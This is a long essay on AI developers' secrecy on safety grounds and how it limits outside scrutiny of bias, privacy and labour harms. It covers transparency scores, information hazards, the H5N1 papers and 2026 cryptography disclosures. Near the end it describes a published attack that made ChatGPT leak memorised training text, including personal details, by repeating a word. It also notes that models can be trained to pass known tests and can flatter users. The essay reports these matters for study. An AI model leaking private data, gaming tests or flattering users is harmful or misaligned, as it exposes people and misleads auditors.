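# AI Secrecy on Safety Grounds and Its Cost to Outside Scrutiny of Present Harms

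## What AI developers keep secret, and from whom

AI secrecy on safety grounds is an AI developer's practice of withholding information about an AI system because publishing it might help someone cause a catastrophe. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Their main products are foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that learn from huge collections of text, images and other data. Other software runs on these models, including chatbots and many of the programs that sort job applications or write up doctors' notes.

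This kind of secrecy withholds information that people outside these companies need to find out how the systems affect the people who live with them. Present harms are harms from AI systems already in use, and the most relevant here are bias, privacy violations and harm to workers. For example, a screening tool might rank equally qualified applicants lower when their names suggest a particular ethnic group. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, such as a group with little laboratory training using a model's advice to grow and release a deadly virus. Outside accountability is the ability of people who do not answer to a developer to find out what it did, judge it and impose consequences.

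Withholding information can both guard against catastrophic misuse and weaken outside accountability. Whether it does both depends largely on what the information is.

### What a developer holds

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run or change the model. The architecture is the design those numbers fit into, and a model's size is roughly the number of weights. The training recipe is the procedure that produced the weights. It covers the order of the training stages and each stage's aim, code and computing power.

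Training data is the material a model learns from. Developers crawl the web for it, download public datasets, license archives from publishers, reuse what their customers typed, pay people to write examples and generate more with other models. The record of where the data came from is often more awkward to publish than the data itself, since it shows whose work and whose personal details were used. Contracts with the data workers who write, label and check training examples cover who employs them, where they live, what they earn, and what protection they get when the material is violent or sexual.

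Testing records include test sets, which are the questions and tasks a developer gives a model to see what it can do and where it is dangerous, and the model's scores. A full record also includes the exact prompts and code, which anyone else would need to repeat the test. Usage records show how many people use a model, where and for what. Complaint records show what problems those people reported. Unpublished research is everything the staff have learned about building models, or about how models fail, that the company keeps internal.

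Developers who withhold something on this list usually cite one of three reasons. Publishing it might help attackers, help competitors, or spoil a test, since a model that has seen the questions in training can score well from memory. More than one reason can apply to the same item.

### Who counts as an outsider

Outsiders differ widely in what information they can get. The public sees what a company publishes and how its products behave. Journalists can add leaks and interviews. Academics can run thousands of systematic queries if they can pay for them or the developer gives them free credits. Affected people, such as a rejected job applicant or someone whose medical details appear in a chatbot's answer, may have the strongest claim to an explanation but are often unaware that a model was involved. Courts can order a company to produce records in a lawsuit. Regulators can demand documents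 where a statute allows it, and legislators can question executives and write such statutes. Contracted evaluators are specialists who test a model for its developer, often before release and under an agreement about what they may reveal.

A developer may share information with some groups while withholding it from others. IBM is the only one of 13 companies compared that lets outside parties such as auditors see the data behind its flagship model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). DeepSeek lets anyone download its model weights but discloses almost nothing about its data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose rather little to the public, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). An accompanying code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation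 they prepare under it.

Even listing who sees what is hard. Of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues studied, five name the outside parties they contract to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba are among those that do not. Only Amazon and IBM disclose whether they give some users special access to a model, and to roughly how many.

### How much developers disclose

The fullest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run. They began it in October 2023 with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), partly to encourage developers to share more. The most recent edition, by Wan and colleagues, is from December 2025. It covers models that were their developers' flagships around May 2025, so it does not include the current generation.

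The scoring uses 100 questions, each worth one point, with no partial credit. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, mainly data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 concern what happens once people are using it. In 2025 seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers searched public documents, and an AI agent searched in parallel to catch what they missed. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Each company then had a week to respond. Scores rose by almost ten points on average during that stage, mostly because companies clarified or corrected what they had disclosed.

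*OpenAI* (2024), an older score sheet from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), assesses GPT-4 line by line. Some of its questions are strict. To earn the point for data sources, a company must name websites, databases or suppliers. Saying that the data came from the internet is not enough, and OpenAI did not earn the point. It also earned no points on who employs its data workers, which countries they are in, what they are paid or what instructions they receive. The question on labour protections was more lenient, and OpenAI earned that point with a footnote saying that workers could opt out of unpleasant tasks and received a market wage.

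The scorers awarded that point for making the statement, and would also have awarded it if OpenAI had reported that it did not protect its workers at all. A company can score high on the index by being forthcoming, even if it behaves badly. An outsider who wants to know whether the footnote is true still has to ask the workers.

Companies scored an average of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

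The scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the test in between. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new and only nine carried over unaltered, and several of the revised ones were stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were also included for the first time, all with low marks; without them, the other nine companies average 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. This matters for the scores because much of the 2024 improvement came from information that companies first published in those reports.

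Some of the decline is nevertheless real, since it shows up in particular documents as well as in the totals. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship, and its score dropped from 60 to 31. Google was so late with the documentation for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took the matter up. OpenAI's score fell 14 points to 35. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

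By contrast, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells mostly to businesses, raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. In 2025, however, it did not publish the computing power, energy use or carbon emissions behind its model, all of which it had published in 2024.

The low averages are easier to trust than the trend, and they are lowest for what goes into a model. Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points on the properties of their training data (how much there is, in which languages, on what subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce it), and eight of the 13 earned none. They averaged 31% on how they acquired the data, 25% on usage data and 32% on risks, but 69% on their acceptable-use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with the model.

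One of the twelve data-acquisition questions covers labour. It asks how a company pays the people who produce its largest sources of new human-made data, where those people are, and what protections they have. Wan and colleagues do not report a separate average for this question, but some companies' totals show whether they answered it. IBM did, since it earned all twelve points, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none. OpenAI earned one. Part of the progress on labour in 2024 came from several companies that earned points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data.

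The table sets the 2025 counts by Wan and colleagues against the inventory above.

| What the developer holds | How many of the 13 companies disclose it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Five release them openly |
| Architecture | Five describe it in detail |
| Training recipe | About half describe the stages of training and their aims; IBM alone releases code for training the model |
| Size of the training data | Five |
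| Licensed data sources | IBM alone |
| Results of capability tests | Twelve |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | Four |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | IBM alone |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | None |
| Detailed statistics on the amount of use | None |

The gap between twelve and four is probably the most telling part of the table. Companies can advertise a good capability score, but publishing a risk result is closer to an admission, and Wan and colleagues suggest that companies fear it could raise their liability. The row on overlap also casts doubt on the disclosures that do exist, because a reader who does not know whether a model saw the test questions in training cannot tell how much its published score means.

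The index includes only two Chinese companies. A newer but much cruder count covers nine leading Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that these developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). The result was available at or before launch for only nine models (1.1% of the 857). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

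Those figures measure what the companies published, and the companies may have run tests in private. The denominator of 857 releases, an average of about 95 for each of the nine companies, presumably includes many minor variants that a developer would not write up separately. The 3.6% is not directly comparable to the index's 32% for risks, because the two measure different things.

Safety is only one possible reason for a developer to disclose little. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as a reason to withhold information about training data, and competition as a reason to withhold information about computing power. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that scored seven earlier models on its own scheme, also suspects that competitive advantage and legal exposure play a part. It concedes in *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* that seven data points cannot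 settle why some companies disclose less than others. Developers do not always separate their reasons. OpenAI cited competition and safety in a single sentence when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Wan and colleagues report three of the reasons companies gave for declining to take part in the 2025 index, and none concerned safety. One company said it was too busy, one said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and one said this sort of transparency was unsuitable for a firm that sells to businesses.

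Comparing companies' scores gives only limited evidence of whether safety concerns explain their secrecy. A developer can answer nearly every question and stay in business, as IBM has. But IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, which is small by industry standards, and a company with a far more capable model could reasonably argue that it has more reason to be careful. Not every company with a low score can make that argument. Midjourney's flagship model generates images, so fear of helping someone grow a virus can hardly explain its score of 14.

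## When information is too dangerous to publish

The safety argument for secrecy is older than OpenAI or Anthropic, and much of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by what gets passed on. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough to guide a well-prepared person even without detailed data. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a public warning about the worst of them shortens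 the search.

AI developers hold information that can be dangerous as data, as an idea, or because of the attention it draws. A model's weights are data. A remark that a certain kind of training made a model much better at virology is an idea, and a competent team elsewhere might need little more to reproduce the result. A report that ranks the most worrying things a model can do draws attention to them, even if every item is in a textbook.

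### Hazards, trade secrets and embarrassments

Bostrom's full list of information hazards is much wider than this. It includes an intellectual property hazard, where a rival firm obtains a company's know-how, and an embarrassment hazard, where awkward facts damage someone's reputation. By this definition, a company that hides an unflattering bias test is managing an information hazard. Calling something an information hazard is therefore not enough to justify secrecy on safety grounds. That requires a narrower sense of the term, in which someone uses the information to hurt third parties.

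One way to judge whether information is too dangerous to publish is to ask who its release would hurt, and how. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. If a competitor copies a training recipe, the holder loses money. If a newspaper learns that a screening tool marks down one ethnic group, the developer's reputation suffers and it may lose a lawsuit. Neither disclosure gives anyone a means of harming the public. The newspaper case resembles Bostrom's example of the police finding out where a criminal is, which is a hazard for the criminal but can still be a good thing.

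A single document can contain dangerous, commercially valuable and embarrassing information. In a developer's report on how well its model answers questions about dangerous viruses, for example, the answers could help an attacker, and the test method may be worth money to a rival. A finding that the safeguards often failed is embarrassing, but an attacker could also use it to choose a model, which makes it a small attention hazard. Separating the dangerous material from the rest takes line-by-line judgement, and the company that does this has an interest in the result.

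### The argument and its premises

At full strength, the argument for withholding a piece of information has five premises:

1. The information gives real help to someone who wants to cause mass harm.
2. Someone with that aim would get hold of it and use it.
3. The harm would be grave and hard to reverse.
4. Publication cannot be undone.
5. Withholding keeps the information away from such people for long enough to matter.

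If all five hold, secrecy is hard to object to. A developer whose model happened to produce an easy method for making a pandemic virus should not post the method online, and I doubt many advocates of openness would disagree.

 The real dispute is over how often the premises hold together.

Attackers usually lack more than information. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight mainly helps strong teams that were already close to finding it. Code helps weaker teams, since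 strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who could not afford to train the model. A model that answers follow-up questions might also supply some of the practical skill that a paper leaves out, so evidence about papers may understate how much weights help an attacker.

Aum also shows that a few people do want to kill on a large scale. It is much harder to estimate how many would act on a given disclosure. Defenders of publication sometimes argue that a hostile state has its own researchers and needs no help. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these defenders are considering only the most capable adversary and ignoring the many with less talent and computing power.

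Whether information is too dangerous to publish depends heavily on how severe the harm could be. When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019, it feared misuses such as fake reviews and fake news, which are bad but leave a society able to recover, as a pandemic might not. It is hard to see how publishing much of what the transparency index covers, such as what data workers earn or which archives a company licensed, could lead to mass harm.

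Publication is practically irreversible because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a company can release withheld information later. This is a good reason to wait when the stakes are high and the facts are unclear. But harmless information is just as hard to recall, so the argument matters only where the harm would be grave. Waiting can also prolong harm if a system that outsiders cannot examine is already hurting people.

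The weakest premise in the case for withholding information is often that withholding works. Other researchers may make the same discovery, an employee may leak it, or someone may steal it. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to the secret. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Secrecy also keeps the information from people who would have used it to protect others.

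### When publication helps defenders

AI researchers began to argue seriously in 2018 about when information is too dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues proposed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that researchers in especially risky areas assess the dangers before publishing, and that the field consider sharing some results only with selected groups. They also suggested borrowing practices from computer security. Whittlestone and Ovadya traced much of the disagreement to differing beliefs and values in *The Tension Between Openness and Prudence in AI Research* (2019), and explored how responsible publication norms might work in practice.

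Shevlane and Dafoe thought the AI field had borrowed too much from computer security. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later, and there are good reasons to think this makes everyone safer. They asked whether those reasons also apply to AI.

They compare how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. One side can benefit far more, even when both learn the same facts. For both sides, the benefit depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how costly it is to spread.

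Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to millions of machines. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because attackers would quite likely have found the flaw themselves.

The balance can tip against publishing a biological weakness, because it can't be fixed with an update as software can. If a paper explains how to make a virus more dangerous, researchers may need years to develop a vaccine, and for some viruses they have not managed it (Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example). Health services must then make the vaccine and give it to people one at a time. The balance shifts back towards publishing where a good treatment can be ready reasonably soon.

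The distinction between digital and biological is only a rough guide, though. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys and change locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Disclosure usually leads to a fix in his field, but often does not in theirs.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse exploits weaknesses that are hard to fix, more like flaws in physical locks than flaws in software. For instance, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that is hard to give up. Detection software might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would bring surveillance and false alarms. The paper tentatively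 concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

That conclusion applies only to research that attackers could use, and it considers only the effects on security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of openness, though they note that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which is necessary for holding them to account. The paper therefore does not justify a developer hiding its complaint records.

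### Marginal risk

Publishing dangerous information may add little risk if attackers already have it. The risk a disclosure adds beyond what attackers can already do is called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this the central test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which deals with models whose weights anyone can download.

The framework for assessing the risk of open models has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would attack and how. The second and third steps are to establish how large the risk is without open models and what defences already exist. The fourth is to gather evidence of the risk that open models add, compared with closed models and with older tools such as search engines. The analyst then assesses how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, and finally states the remaining uncertainties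 and assumptions.

The comparison with older tools is the easiest step to skip. A test might show that a model correctly answers alarming questions about pathogens, but if a library or web search gives the same answers as quickly, the model has added almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found the research insufficient to determine how large the marginal risk was. They were judging the evidence available in early 2024, on models far weaker than today's, and their finding did not show that the risk was small. The marginal risk has to be reassessed as models improve.

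Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a disclosure matters less if attackers would discover the same thing themselves. But they reject the argument that publishing is fine because another researcher will soon do it anyway, or because a paper adds only a little to the literature. If everyone reasons that way, the field ends up publishing everything an attacker needs in a series of papers that each look harmless. They want each researcher to ask what the whole field should decide.

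Both points seem right, and they are compatible if the baseline includes only what attackers can already do. It should leave out what careless researchers might soon publish, at least while the field might still agree to hold back.

### A rule for withholding

These considerations can be put into a simple rule. A developer should withhold an item only if

**p × H > D + A**

where

- *p* is the probability of misuse that publishing the item would add;
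- *H* is the harm if that misuse happens;
- *D* is the item's value to defenders, meaning the harm they could prevent by knowing it;
- *A* is its value to outside accountability, meaning the harm that outsiders could expose and stop.

The formula does not include commercial loss or embarrassment. A company may have lawful reasons to protect its trade secrets, but those reasons need a separate defence.

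The rule applies to each item separately, so a company cannot justify withholding a whole report because one page is dangerous. A larger left side is necessary to justify withholding an item but not sufficient, since a delay, a summary or disclosure to a small group may still be better than complete silence.

One objection is that if the harm is a pandemic with millions of deaths, even a tiny *p* seems to outweigh any benefit to a few thousand job applicants, so a company could withhold almost anything. The best reply is to require a specific path from the item to the harm. A list of licensed newspaper archives has no such path, so *p* is zero however large *H* is. Secrecy can also contribute to a catastrophe if outsiders would have caught a dangerous defect that the developer missed, so very large harms can belong on the right side too.

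Another difficulty is who estimates the values, since the developer usually knows most about *p* and has the least reason to be generous about *A*. Bostrom, who took information hazards more seriously than almost anyone, warned that policies restricting information "have often served special interests." He also thought scholars would be biased in favour of their own fields, and that a society which decided to steer research should include less prejudiced outsiders in the decision.

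### The H5N1 papers

Biologists fought publicly over these questions in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, a common laboratory stand-in for people. The natural virus rarely spread from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections.

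In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the teams' conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The following month flu researchers paused such experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year.

Fouchier had already described the result at a conference in September, so anyone following the field knew it could be done. The board could still limit the data hazard but could do little about the idea, and the dispute drew far more attention to the work than two technical papers normally get.

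The details might also have helped defend against an outbreak, because laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the same mutations in wild and farmed birds and raise the alarm early. Critics doubted that monitoring was quick or thorough enough for that. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for the obvious compromise, giving the details only to people who needed them, and favoured full publication after a delay.

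In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had meanwhile clarified that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, which lowered some people's estimate of *H*. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

No misuse of the papers has come to light since. That is weak evidence that the board was right, because 14 years without misuse would be very likely even if the risk were one in a thousand per year. The vote may be more instructive, because a third of the 18 specialists disagreed with the majority after considering the same manuscripts.

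### Encryption in late 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break much of the cryptography in use today, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" replacements. In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in both old and new systems, and their developers did not treat all the findings the same way.

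The easiest case came in July, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a flaw in HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that HAWK was still under evaluation and nobody had adopted it. Birch (2026) recounts in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that its designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. Disclosing the flaw gave attackers no working system to exploit and kept defenders from adopting a weak standard.

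The lattice results of November needed more care. Several post-quantum standards rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on some of these problems. Anthropic shared the work privately with outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it on 30 November. The outside panel released its own verdict the same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

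The panel found that the attack matters mainly in theory. If engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes in use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would not be nearly enough. So *p* was tiny for the moment, while defenders could respond by choosing higher security levels and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. But the panel expects others to improve the attack.

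CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Details of failed attacks help defenders learn what to rely on. They might also save an attacker some time, but that seems a minor drawback.

Even two weeks of confidentiality allowed rumours to build up, including false claims that a widely used system had been broken, as Martin (2026) describes in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, nevertheless argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. This delay was handled about as well as a delay can be, since it was short and ended with the full papers and an independent assessment.

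The hard case became public on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement on the NSA website, they said the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The next day Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Its technology chief would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

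On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said the findings were theirs, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Each company had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies alerted the US government and discussed with officials how much to reveal, and how soon. They will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they have not named the affected algorithms. The rule treats these three items differently.

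The case for withholding the methods is strong. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes NSA guidance warning that adversaries already collect encrypted material in the hope of reading it later. No update protects a message that someone has already copied, so in this respect the flaw is closer to a virus than to an ordinary software bug. Most defenders need to move to the post-quantum standards, which the two companies say are unaffected, and they can do so without knowing the methods.

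It is uncertain how long the secret will last. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their migration in the first half of 2027, but Britain's timetable gives even its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Secrecy helps most if the migration finishes before someone less careful makes the same discovery, and outsiders cannot judge how likely that is.

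Whether to publish the names of the algorithms is harder to decide. Organisations could use the names to decide which systems to replace first. But a name is also an idea hazard, since it would show every other team with a capable model where to look. Withholding the names has worked only partly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) lists several well-known figures who have offered the public hints or guesses, including an engineer who tried to infer the answer from the NSA's guidance. A determined attacker can read those posts, and an ordinary hospital or bank has no good way to tell which are right.

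Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. The official messages have not helped. On the day of the joint statement, a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat." *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption but still advise businesses to move quickly. Bostrom noted that partial information is sometimes the danger, in which case the best response may be to provide more.

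The case for secrecy is weakest for the discovery dates. They might give a rival some sense of how hard the flaws were to find, but they probably would not help anyone read a message. They would show how long the companies and the government knew about the flaws before warning the people who depend on the encryption.

Outsiders cannot currently check any of these judgements. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics itself. He wants people outside the national security agencies to take part in such decisions.

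## What outsiders need to know to find bias, privacy violations and labour abuses

The value of a piece of information to outside accountability, the *A* in the rule for withholding, depends on how investigations work. Someone looking for bias can start by using the model. A privacy investigator usually needs to know what data the model was trained on, and a labour investigator has to find the workers.

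### Testing a model for bias

The standard test for hiring bias predates AI screening. Researchers invent pairs of job applicants who differ only in their names, apply for real jobs on their behalf, and count how often each group gets a call back. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this test to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers asked each model for a yes or no answer on whether an applicant should get a telephone interview.

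The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, treated both applicants alike in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it accepted only the applicant with the White name 953 times and only the one with the Black name 443 times. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. The researchers copied the design of an earlier field experiment, which had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction at 108 large American companies.

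None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those gaps could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

All of this took only black-box access, the ability to send a model inputs and see its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always get at least this much. Black-box tests show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. An auditor can also ask a model the same question thousands of times, which a human recruiter would not tolerate.

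The result still depends on the auditor's choices. Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt, required a one-word answer, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's newer models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that a test's design can have effects comparable in size to the demographic bias the test is meant to measure.

A model is also only one part of a hiring tool. The vendor adds instructions, filters and scoring, so an auditor who tests the model alone may miss a bias in the tool or find one that the tool corrects. To test the tool, an outsider needs to know which model it runs on and what instructions it gets, and the vendor and the employer hold that information. A lawsuit is one way to get it, but most rejected applicants will never get as far as those suing Workday. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company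 must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Tracing a bias to its cause

Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal came from post-training, the later stages of training in which developers adjust how a model behaves. They suspect developers first overcorrected a bias that models had picked up from the web, then got closer to neutral. This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it. Of two Llama models that Meta released four months apart, the larger had a gap of 0.16 points and the smaller had a gap of 3.01, so size may also matter.

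To settle the question, an outsider would need the post-training examples, the instructions for the people who rated the model's answers, and the rules for filtering web text. Copies of the model saved before and after each training stage would help even more. Open weights alone are not enough, since anyone can download the weights of both Llama models and the question is still unsettled.

Outside researchers can sometimes find part of the cause of a bias through careful experiments. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines how the wording of a job advertisement affects the scores that six downloadable models give candidates. Assertive, "agentic" wording lowered women's scores, and "communal" wording, which stresses cooperation, partly undid this. Wording that hinted at excluding certain groups lowered non-White candidates' scores more than agentic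 wording lowered women's. On a scale from 0 (no difference between groups) to 1 (complete separation), the effect was 0.309 for women and between 0.646 and 0.758 for non-White candidates.

The researchers then removed the labels that stated a candidate's demographic group and found that these labels were the main cause of the bias. An employer could delete such labels right away, but the finding doesn't explain why the models learned to react to them.

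*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits also require white-box and outside-the-box access. White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's weights and internal workings. Outside-the-box access gives them the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

Because a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, a black-box test can reveal failures but can't rule out others. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model why it rejected someone does not help much, because a language model's explanation of its decision often doesn't match what produced it.

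Casper and colleagues illustrate white-box access with a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor who sees just the outputs can only collect cases where the model did not adapt, but one who can also see the model's internal activity can check whether it reveals the user's politics at all. If it does not, the model is unlikely to be adapting to them, and that finding is better evidence than a collection of good examples. Auditors could in principle run the same check for an applicant's race. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are still imperfect.

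Outside-the-box access is probably more useful for finding causes. An auditor who knows that the people who rated a model's answers all came from one narrow group knows which biases to look for. An auditor who knows that the developer has already tested for racial bias but not age bias can spend the budget on testing for age bias. An auditor with the training data can trace a bias to the material that caused it.

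The papers for and against black-box audits conflict less than their titles suggest. Black-box access is enough to detect a gap like the one in GPT-3.5-turbo, but not to explain it or to rule out other bias in a model.

Developers have given more than one reason for refusing deeper access. One is that leaks could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse the model, and Casper and colleagues take both risks seriously. The misuse argument is strongest for weights and much weaker for the instructions given to raters. When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it argued that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify a system than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and it is about whether access is useful, not whether it is dangerous.

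### When the model disappears

Other people can check an outsider's finding of bias only while the model is available. In March 2023 OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would stop supporting Codex, a model for writing computer code, by that Thursday. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts and called that a likely undercount. Without the model, nobody could rerun those experiments. If a newer model gave a different result, the original paper might be wrong or the models might simply differ.

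After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access to Codex for an unspecified "limited period of time." At the time, it kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months. Safety does not seem to have been a reason for withdrawing Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports that OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as the replacement and said it would improve users' results. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse in some settings.

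Discrimination cases take years, and an applicant whom a model rejected in 2024 needs the 2024 version. The comparison by Gao and colleagues rests on a single model from 2023 that happened to still be available. If OpenAI had withdrawn it, nobody could have shown that the direction of the bias had changed. Running old models costs money, so a company can't be expected to offer every version to the public for ever, but it could keep archived versions for auditors, which would avoid most of the cost.

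### Extracting training data from ChatGPT

A model can violate someone's privacy by repeating personal details from its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made ChatGPT do this by asking it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", for ever. After up to a few hundred repetitions, the model often began producing other text. Most of it was nonsense, but a small part matched its training data word for word.

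Proving the match was harder because OpenAI had not published the training data. The researchers built a substitute by combining four public datasets into nine terabytes of text. They counted a passage as extracted only if at least 50 tokens in a row (a token is a word or part of one) appeared there verbatim. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. One contained a person's email signature with contact details. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorised details in 16.9% of them. Ordinary users would have seen far less memorised text, since normal conversation rarely triggers it.

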